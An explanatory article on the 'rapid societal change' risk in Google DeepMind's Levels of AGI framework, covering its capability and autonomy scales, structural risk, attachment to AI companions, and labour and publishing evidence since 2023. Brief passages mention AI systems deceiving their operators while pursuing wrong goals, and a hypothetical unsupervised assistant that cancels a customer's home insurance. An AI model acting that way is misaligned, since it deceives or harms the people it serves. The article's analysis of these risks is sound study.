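# Rapid societal change as a risk in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework

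## The framework's two scales: capability and autonomy

Levels of AGI is a framework for classifying artificial intelligence (AI) systems on two scales: how capable a system is, and how much autonomy people give it when they use it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), all at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, set out the framework in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They listed example risks beside each step of the autonomy scale. At Autonomy Level 3, where a person and an AI system work as equals, the two risks listed are anthropomorphization (attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to a machine) and "rapid societal change", which they did not explain there. The meaning of "rapid societal change" depends on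 how the two scales fit together.

Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, directs DeepMind's research on human-AI interaction. Her seven co-authors were Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his colleagues Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Tris Warkentin. They posted a preprint in November 2023 and presented the work as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024 (Morris et al., 2024). A September 2025 revision renamed the "Virtuoso" capability level "Exceptional".

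### Why the authors wanted levels

The framework was partly meant to address confusion over what "AGI" means. In *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2024) wrote that 100 AI experts asked to define the term would likely give 100 related but different definitions. The full paper examines nine prominent ones. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived. People who use the word so differently can disagree about when AGI will come, or how dangerous it will be, even when they agree about what particular systems can do.

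Most of these definitions also treated AGI as a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues thought this obscured too much, since policymakers watching for one decisive moment may miss risks that appear well before it. They instead proposed a series of levels, modeled on the levels of driving automation, which they believed had clarified discussion of policy and progress in autonomous vehicles. Each level was to have its own tests, risks and changes in how people work with AI.

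The driving levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and run from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines them by the roles that the system's design assigns to the human user and the automated system, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

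The comparison with cars is slightly inexact, because Levels of AGI has two scales and SAE's driving levels have one. The capability scale borrows SAE's numbered levels but measures how good the system is, which SAE's scale does not. The autonomy scale is closer in substance to the driving levels, because both divide roles between person and machine.

### The capability scale

Capability has two parts, performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. "Levels of AGI" combines performance and generality in a grid and fills it with examples of familiar software.

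| Capability level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved | Calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small online tasks) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
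| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; the authors call this artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Above the Emerging level, the framework compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers, not the whole human population. The rating is a minimum for most tasks, so a Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks but may be far better at some.

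Morris and colleagues judged the 2023 chatbots ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on getting facts right. They therefore rated all three Emerging AGI overall. Several rival definitions of AGI can also be placed on the same grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's corresponds to Emerging AGI, OpenAI's to Virtuoso AGI, and Competent AGI comes closest to what many earlier writers had in mind.

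Morris says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that people appreciate having a "very practical, empirical definition", but the definition is less empirical than it sounds. The paper gives percentiles but no list of tasks on which to measure them. It also leaves open what share of tasks a system must pass, suggesting only that it would be very high and probably short of 100%. It describes its own placements of systems as approximate. For now, a claim that a model has reached Competent AGI is a judgment rather than a measured score.

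How well an AI system performs in practice depends on its interface as well as its capability. "Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can. But the paper adds that DALL-E 2 might perform one level lower in practice, at Competent, because most users find it hard to write prompts that get the best out of it.

### The autonomy scale

The capability scale rates what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. "Levels of AGI" deliberately adopts this principle, which it calls "potential, not deployment". This keeps the ratings independent of how a system is used, but it also leaves out much of what determines harm. A model confined to a laboratory gets the same rating as the same model with access to someone's bank account.

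The second scale, autonomy, describes six styles of interaction between people and AI. For each one, "Levels of AGI" lists the capability at which it becomes "possible" or "likely" and some risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | What the human and the AI do | Capability that unlocks it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Human does everything | None needed | None new (the risks of the status quo) |
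| 1: AI as a Tool | Human controls the task; AI automates routine parts | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
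| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Anthropomorphization (e.g. parasocial relationships); rapid societal change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | AI leads; human gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks | Possible: Virtuoso Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass labor displacement; widespread boredom and loss of purpose; humans no longer seeming exceptional |
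| 5: AI as an Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Likely: Virtuoso AGI or ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond, here with an AI persona. Misalignment means a system pursues something other than what its users or designers intended.

The two scales are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 5, but their levels do not correspond. For example, Autonomy Level 3 becomes likely with a general system at capability Level 2. "Expert" is also the name of both capability Level 3 and Autonomy Level 4.

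### From capability to risk

The paper first links the two scales through what it calls unlocking. A capability level unlocks an interaction style when people could possibly, or would probably, deploy that style successfully and adopt it. The thresholds are usually higher for narrow systems than for general ones. For example, AI as a Consultant becomes likely at the Expert level for narrow AI but at the lower Emerging level for AGI. According to the paper, this is because general systems develop unevenly. A model that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarizing, which is enough for someone who wants a summary.

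Morris and colleagues suspected that Autonomy Levels 3 to 5 work well only if the system has social and self-monitoring abilities as well as skill at the task. These include knowing when to ask a human for help and judging accurately what the other person knows and wants. For example, a chess engine that beats its student every time can still be a poor training partner if it can't tell what the student understands.

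A system's capability makes a level of autonomy possible, but people still choose whether to use it. "Levels of AGI" stresses that the best choice is not necessarily the most autonomous one. It gives the example of a world full of fully self-driving (Level 5) cars, where there would still be reasons to keep some cars with no automation: teaching learners, running driving tests, driving for pleasure, and coping with weather in which the sensors fail. System designers make this choice as well as end users. A company that offers its model only as a button in a word processor, for example, has already made most of the decision for its customers.

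Risk depends on the interaction style people choose, and also on the system's capability. A more capable system can do more damage in the same role, but greater capability can also reduce some risks. Morris and colleagues expected Expert AGI to be less prone than weaker systems to getting the task wrong. They claimed that considering capability and interaction style together gives a better assessment of risk than considering capability alone.

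Suppose a company has one language model, rated Emerging AGI, and puts it to three uses.

In the first example, a law firm gives the model 200 pages of witness statements and asks for a summary. This is Autonomy Level 2, AI as a Consultant, which the table lists as likely for an Emerging AGI. The model works only when a lawyer asks it to, and the lawyer decides what to do with the result. The obvious danger is over-trust, where the summary reads well, nobody checks it against the statements, and an error goes into a court filing.

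Next the company gives the same model a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations, and sells it as a companion. The model's underlying skill has not changed. "Levels of AGI" lists social interaction with AI-generated personalities as an example of Autonomy Level 3, which it describes as possible, though not yet likely, with an Emerging AGI. A factual error now matters less than it did to the law firm, but the user may come to believe that the persona cares about them and arrange some of their life around that belief.

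Finally the company connects the model to a customer's email, calendar and bank account and lets it run without supervision. The customer tells it to cut household spending, and it cancels the home insurance, which is a small case of misalignment. The other risk in this row, concentration of power, would appear only if the arrangement spread, because whoever controlled the assistants of millions of people would influence millions of decisions.

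The third use also shows that people can try a level of autonomy before it is "unlocked." "Levels of AGI" lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and predicts that they will need Virtuoso AGI or better. Its definition of Autonomy Level 5 also includes good behavior, since the AI is supposed to act in line with human wishes without constant oversight and know when to consult someone. But the company in the example can hand over the bank account whenever it likes, and the framework would classify this as a style of use that the model's capability does not support. The table is therefore better read as a forecast of when each style will work well enough to spread than as a guarantee that nobody will try it sooner.

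### How this differs from older automation scales

Engineers had been ranking automation for decades before the Levels of AGI framework. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of sharing work between operator and computer. As quoted by Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, the scale runs from "the computer offers no assistance" to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. At intermediate levels, the computer might, for example, suggest a single option. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the approach in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by asking which functions of a system to automate, and how far. A designer could then automate information gathering heavily while leaving decisions to a person.

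Morris and colleagues called this tradition computer-centric because it measures how much control the designer gives up to the machine. Their own scale is meant to describe the working relationship between the person and the AI. Unlike a pure control scale, it also includes an estimate of how capable the AI must be for each relationship to work, and the risks that follow from combining that capability with that relationship.

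For support, "Levels of AGI" cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that more automation need not mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman traces the opposite belief to Sheridan and Verplank's list and finds the same unnecessary trade-off in SAE's driving levels. He prefers to plot control and automation on separate axes, so a design can score high on both.

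Shneiderman's views support the framework only in part. The autonomy scale still runs along a single line, from a human who does everything to an AI that acts alone, and the human's part shrinks at nearly every step. It has no separate place for a highly automated system that a person firmly controls, the kind of design Shneiderman most wants to encourage. He also rejects outright the idea behind Autonomy Level 3, that AI can be a collaborator. Computers, he writes, "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and he argues that designers who stop thinking of them that way will build better tools. Morris and colleagues made the collaborator a level of its own and placed the warning about rapid societal change at that level.

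## Why rapid societal change is listed under AI as a collaborator

Morris and colleagues neither define "rapid societal change" nor argue for placing it at Autonomy Level 3. They use the phrase twice. In the autonomy table, they list it after anthropomorphization in the Level 3 row, under "Example Risks Introduced". In the caption of the capability table, they write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". Any explanation of the placement must therefore be partly inferred from these two passages and from what they wrote about risk elsewhere.

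Rapid societal change is unusual in its column because it can be good, whereas de-skilling, over-trust and misalignment are plainly bad. A society that learned to cure most cancers within five years, for example, would change rapidly. The danger presumably lies in the speed of the change and whether people can cope with it.

In the early version of the paper, Morris and her co-authors wrote "rapid social change" in the caption but "rapid societal change" in the Level 3 row. They later changed the caption to match the row, which suggests they meant the same thing in both places, although the change could be simple copy-editing.

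### Capability or collaboration

The caption links rapid societal change to a capability, but the table lists it in the row for a way of using AI. Competent AGI connects the two because it is one of the two capabilities that Morris and colleagues expect to make collaboration likely. The simplest inference is that they expected society to change quickly once AI reached the Competent level, so they put the risk in the collaborator row. If so, collaboration need not be what causes the change.

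Other rows fit the same pattern. The text of "Levels of AGI" associates job displacement with Expert AGI, and the table lists mass labor displacement at Autonomy Level 4, which Expert AGI makes likely. The text also predicts that AI systems that deceive their operators in pursuit of the wrong goal will become a concern at the top two capability levels. Those levels unlock Autonomy Level 5, where the table lists misalignment. Rapid societal change may well have been placed at Level 3 in the same way.

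Expert Narrow AI, the other capability that makes collaboration likely, also suggests that working with AI as an equal is not enough to change society rapidly. *Levels of AGI* rated systems such as DALL-E 2 as Expert Narrow AI in 2023, so this capability already existed. If collaboration were enough, there would have been reason to expect rapid change from those systems too, but the caption mentions only Competent AGI.

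Still, capability can't be the whole explanation. In the early version, Morris and her co-authors wrote that capabilities alone "do not determine destiny" where risk is concerned. If a laboratory achieved Competent AGI but never let anyone outside use it, society would hardly change. People first have to bring the system into offices, schools and homes, a step already included in the paper's definition of unlocking.

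The fuller argument therefore seems to be that Competent AGI makes AI a useful partner, many people adopt it, and their adoption changes society. The change would be broad as well as fast because a system that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would be useful in many occupations at about the same time, whereas a narrow system might transform one trade.

### Structural risk

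Rapid societal change fits best among what Morris and colleagues call structural risks. They take the term from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) for the national security site Lawfare. Allan Dafoe later co-wrote *Levels of AGI*.

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay appeared, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, meaning unethical use of a system, and accidents, meaning unintended behavior by the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people using these categories tend to consider only the last step before the harm. A technology can also do damage by changing the pressures people face, even if it works properly and everyone means well. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the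 outbreak and scope of the war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but this explanation doesn't depend on the railways malfunctioning or being misused.

One way to recognize a structural risk is to ask whether a change in one person's behavior would have made much difference. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever individual acts differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. One of their examples is labor displacement, which could happen simply because AI makes replacing workers with machines more attractive to firms.

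Rapid societal change usually passes this test. Suppose most students at a university write their essays with a capable AI partner. One student who writes without AI may just get lower marks, and one lecturer who goes back to handwritten exams doesn't restore the value of the degree. The university would have to change how it assesses everyone, which takes time.

### The pace of adaptation

Morris and colleagues were particularly worried about the speed of AI progress. They warned of systemic risks, such as unstable international relations, "if the rate of progression between levels outpaces regulation or diplomacy". They also thought progress between levels might be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills could reach the next level especially quickly. Together, these remarks suggest that AI could change faster than institutions can respond. Morris and colleagues' own example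 is the military advantage of the first nation to reach superintelligence, so applying the argument to Competent AGI is an inference.

A university might need two years to redesign its accounting degree and three more to teach it to the first class. If AI advances from Emerging to Competent in those five years, the graduates will have learned to supervise a system that makes beginners' mistakes, but will have to work with one that matches the median accountant. If the same advance took twenty years, the university could revise the degree several times, and its graduates would be much better prepared to work with equally capable AI.

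Later work at DeepMind makes the concern about time more explicit. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Legg and Dafoe, consider it plausible that AI systems will automate research and development, producing better systems that speed up the research further. This would leave developers "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems. The paper assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but it sets no limit on how much progress could fit into a year. Progress that looks smooth to a researcher could therefore still be abrupt for legislatures and schools, which follow calendar schedules. Shah and colleagues were planning for systems up to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent, and treat this feedback loop only as a possibility.

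Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, gives another reason to worry about speed. He expected the side effects of AI to arrive "all at once", partly because AI makes people more efficient at pursuing their targets. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the second author of Levels of AGI, posted this list on his personal blog two months before the preprint and thanked Morris and Fiedel for their feedback. The post doesn't discuss the autonomy table, but it shows his thinking at the time.

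Many institutions rely on people pursuing a measurable stand-in for what society wants. Presidential candidates, for example, pursue electoral votes, and the system works only if winning votes goes along with governing well. When campaigns become too good at winning votes for their own sake, candidates start to lie and to sabotage their rivals' useful policies. Sohl-Dickstein predicted that AI would make people better at hitting many such targets at once, and that unexpected parts of society would break as a result.

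He also argued that social disruption could damage the institutions people need to handle later, larger dangers. If he is right, when society changes faster than people can adapt, they also become slower to adapt. This would be a good reason to warn about societal change at Level 3, before the labor displacement and misalignment risks at higher levels.

Rapid progress in AI need not mean rapid change in society, however, which weakens the argument. Morris and colleagues themselves note that systems capable of valuable work may not do it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. For example, a hospital can slow the change to a pace it can manage by requiring years of trials before it uses a diagnostic system.

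Competition can weaken that kind of caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' "machine speed". The gap between adoption and adjustment is likely to be widest in cases like education, where students can take up a free chatbot within a term but the exam board meets once a year.

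### How collaboration encourages anthropomorphization

The other Level 3 risk follows much more directly from working alongside an AI. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe the psychology behind it in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study to which Morris and Dafoe contributed. People know more about human minds than about any other kind, so they use that knowledge to interpret whatever behaves a little like a human. They do this largely involuntarily, but only when something prompts it, such as a system having a human name or voice, calling itself "I", claiming to feel sad, or remembering which band the user likes. Lonely people seem to be especially susceptible.

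Until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation, so an AI that can do so strongly prompts people to anthropomorphize it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this tendency, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive language gives people the impression of a mind behind it, and knowing that they are talking to a machine may not be enough to dispel that impression.

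An AI assistant's memory can make a series of conversations feel like a relationship. In a chapter that Morris co-wrote, Gabriel and colleagues contrast AI assistants with search engines. A search engine user asks a question, gets an answer and leaves. An assistant can talk at length, return to the subject a week later and recall what the user said. People usually come to trust one another through such long and repeated contact. The user may then confide in the assistant, and confide more if it replies with apparent sympathy. The relationship is one-sided, yet users can come to feel responsible for the assistant's well-being. When the company behind the Replika companion app made its personas less affectionate, some users said they were heartbroken.

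Shared goals probably strengthen the effect, though the evidence is less direct. Freire and colleagues cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello's argument that cooperation and reading others' intentions helped shape human thought. A persona that plans a project with someone, and appears to care how it turns out, plausibly draws on the same habits. Joint goals and back-and-forth coordination are part of the definition of AI as a Collaborator, while someone using a grammar checker encounters very little of either. Memory also makes the collaborator role easier to sustain.

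Anthropomorphization doesn't require a capable system, though. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA relied on superficial language tricks, yet users still credited it with understanding. Gabriel and colleagues mention people who clean the floor themselves so that their Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can rest. But Freire and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the illusion soon fades with ELIZA but survives with modern language models. Greater capability may therefore do more to prolong an attachment than to start one.

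Anthropomorphization could also lead to societal change. Gabriel and colleagues speculate that many people might come to prefer undemanding AI company to messier human company, weakening the social ties communities depend on. They cite the smartphone as an earlier novelty that changed how people socialize. Widespread attachment to AI would be a societal change caused by this style of interaction. But Gabriel and colleagues describe these risks as hypothetical, and the idea doesn't explain why the caption links rapid change to Competent AGI.

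### Problems with the placement

Many Level 3 uses carry neither the risk of attachment to the AI nor that of rapid societal change. Morris and colleagues give two examples for the level. One is a chess player who trains with a chess-playing AI. The player might do this for years without growing attached to it, and if every club player did the same, little would change outside chess. The other is entertainment through AI-generated personalities, which clearly invites attachment but would change society rapidly only if a very large number of people took it up.

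The timing of rapid change also matches that of collaboration only loosely. Collaboration becomes possible with Emerging AGI, the level at which "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT in 2023. People could therefore treat an AI as a partner, and become attached to it, well before AI reaches the Competent level, when rapid change is expected, according to the caption.

Rapid societal change is also hard to separate from some of the risks in other rows. The table lists disruption of established industries at Level 1 and mass labor displacement at Level 4, and both are societal changes that can be rapid. The term may refer to changes that fall between the two, such as new ways of teaching, campaigning or making friends while most people keep their jobs, but "Levels of AGI" doesn't explain it.

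*Levels of AGI* states that below Expert AGI, risks "likely stem more from human actions", such as misuse. This makes the listing harder to explain. Competent AGI is below Expert AGI, yet rapid societal change looks like a structural risk, the kind that Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrasted with harm traceable to one person's actions. This is not quite a contradiction, because the remark is hedged and adopting a new system is also a human action.

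A more serious problem is that the autonomy levels leave out how many people use AI in a given way. Ten physicists who treat an AI as an equal are at Level 3, but they might affect hardly anyone else for years. The table puts people who let a recommender system choose most of their entertainment at Level 2, yet hundreds of millions of them could change a country's politics and culture.

Another group at DeepMind had treated scale separately a month before the Levels of AGI preprint. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides the evaluation of AI into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects wider systems such as the economy. To study misinformation, for example, researchers would check whether a model tends to get facts wrong, whether its users believe the errors, and whether the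 public loses trust in shared media. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues point out that some effects emerge only when a system is used on a large scale, and that an effect too small to detect in individual users can be significant across a society.

Levels of AGI has no scale for the third layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts wide use in its own category, defining systemic risks as those that "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy". By that definition, rapid societal change is a systemic risk, but Morris and colleagues list it under a style of interaction.

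### Replies to the objections

Morris and colleagues could answer much of this by pointing to their column heading, "Example Risks Introduced". They claim only to give examples, so a harmless chess trainer doesn't refute them. "Introduced" also suggests that a risk starts to matter at a given level and may continue at higher ones. Simple AI tools could begin to disrupt an industry at Level 1, and AI collaborators and experts could disrupt it further at Levels 3 and 4. If risks often accumulate this way, the blurred boundaries between these levels matter less, though greater capability can also reduce some risks.

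"Levels of AGI" also presents its treatment of risk as unfinished. It calls a more complete analysis of the risks at each level "a critical step" toward a taxonomy that could guide research and policy, and it expects that the risks might evolve as society adapts to AI. Weidinger and colleagues lend this some support by describing the boundaries between their own layers as gradual and noting that problems among individual users can foreshadow wider ones. It is therefore reasonable to list rapid societal change under AI as a collaborator, because wider effects may follow once people start treating AI as an equal partner.

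The drawback of these replies is that the more freely a risk can move between rows, the less its row helps anyone decide what to do about it. The row is useful for anthropomorphization, because a developer can stop a persona from claiming to have feelings, limit what it remembers, or offer the model as a consultant instead of a collaborator. But one developer's restraint does little to slow societal change, because customers who want a collaborator can buy one from a competitor.

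Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their technical safety plan for a similar reason. Such risks often call for new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to provide. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had urged people working on AI policy to start on those while things were still relatively calm. Otherwise, they warned, people would have to work out how to deliberate while also looking for solutions.

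## How the Level 3 risks compare with events since 2023

Attachment to AI is easier to study than rapid societal change, the other Level 3 risk, because researchers can give people different chatbots and compare the results. They can't run that experiment on a whole society, so the evidence on rapid societal change comes from surveys, employment figures and the experience of particular institutions.

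### Attachment to AI

Many people have now used AI for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also found a figure of 33% among 2,028 UK adults, although its question covered social interaction and emotional support as well as companionship. Only 4% used AI this way every day.

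These figures measure use rather than attachment, so someone who tried a companion once counts the same as someone who talks to one every night. In most of the countries Gallup studied, young people were most likely to rate their AI companionship as middling, and about 93% of all those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship.

An experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives better evidence of attachment and its cause. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity to shift its behavior, to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one version each, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with people who had the colder versions, those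 with the warmer ones scored about 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and about 10 points higher on feeling understood, both on 100-point scales.

The study assigned people to versions at random, so the difference in warmth must have caused the difference in attachment. The effect was modest, and moderately warm models produced more attachment than the warmest. Over the month, the warm models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4, while sadness at parting grew. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. People were coming to want something they enjoyed less, which is close to what Morris and colleagues presumably feared when they listed parasocial relationships as a risk.

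However, a more human-like design doesn't always have this effect. In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A voice seems more human than text, yet people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. These advantages faded among heavy users.

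### Loneliness

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Its researchers acknowledged that loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both.

Fang and colleagues' results on heavy use have the same problem, even though they come from a randomized trial. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the decrease.

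Following people for longer shows more about whether companion use or low well-being came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tracked users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but people who keep using a companion for a year may still differ from those who stop in ways that affect their well-being.

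A randomized trial found no such harm. For 21 days, its 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, or a large one confined to a few vulnerable people.

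The strongest evidence that AI increases loneliness comes from people who did not use it mainly for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and blocked their access to AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference that was still present two weeks after the study ended. The two-week group also met more people in person. Some participants said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

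These participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer its most devoted users might refuse. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

Still, 84% of the participants said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most of this use looks like Autonomy Level 2, AI as a Consultant. An employee who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may never become attached to it, but no longer asks a colleague. AI could therefore weaken social ties without the anthropomorphization that the table lists at Level 3.

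### Signs of rapid change

More than a billion people now use AI. In a survey cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), 39.4% of US adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted the personal computer three years after its introduction. The paper also cites Pew Research Center polling in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

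*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from less hiring rather than layoffs. New graduates would feel a drop in hiring first, and *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reported that some of them, especially in computer science, faced a job market as tough as in a major recession.

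The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US named AI only as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure assumes that hiring would otherwise have continued on its old trend, but other things changed at about the same time. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A convincing argument that AI wasn't involved would have to explain why office work in particular has shrunk, but the timing alone doesn't show whether AI was a cause.

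The link with AI is clearer at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the committee adopted experimental rules that limit each author to five papers, make submissions and author names public, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Even with the limit, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

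This is a good small-scale example of structural risk. One author declining to use AI would barely reduce the number of papers, so the committee had to change the rules for everyone, which it did in time for the next conference.

### Signs of slow change

The wider economy shows much less sign of transformation. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. Most of that increase comes from spending on AI rather than using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

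The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect this. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organizations adopting those products and reorganizing around them. In their historical example, electricity, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required.

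Narayanan and Kapoor also question the comparison with the personal computer. Trying a free chatbot takes a minute, whereas a computer in the early 1980s was a major purchase. They point out that although about 40% of US adults used generative AI in 2024, the same research estimated that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but the distinction between having used AI and relying on it still matters.

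But slow productivity growth doesn't show that society is changing slowly. If students stop writing their own essays, or teenagers take their worries to a chatbot instead of a parent, GDP may hardly move. The evidence so far fits rapid change in a few areas, such as academic publishing and hiring for junior office jobs, and much less change in the wider economy. Morris and colleagues didn't specify how much of society would have to change for their warning to come true.

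Slow change can also be dangerous, even if no AI system rebels and no single step looks alarming. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over more of that work, the government can ignore them, much as some oil-rich states can. People also lose influence as workers and consumers, and with it some of their power to push for better laws.

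The argument is speculative, because it assumes that AI will eventually replace most human contributions and that voters won't use their remaining power to stop their loss of influence. But if it is right, slower change would help only if people used the extra time to protect their influence. A warning about *rapid* change could even mislead a government into thinking that gradual change is safe.

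### The pace gap in numbers

If institutions are too slow for AI, the gap should be measurable, at least for capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

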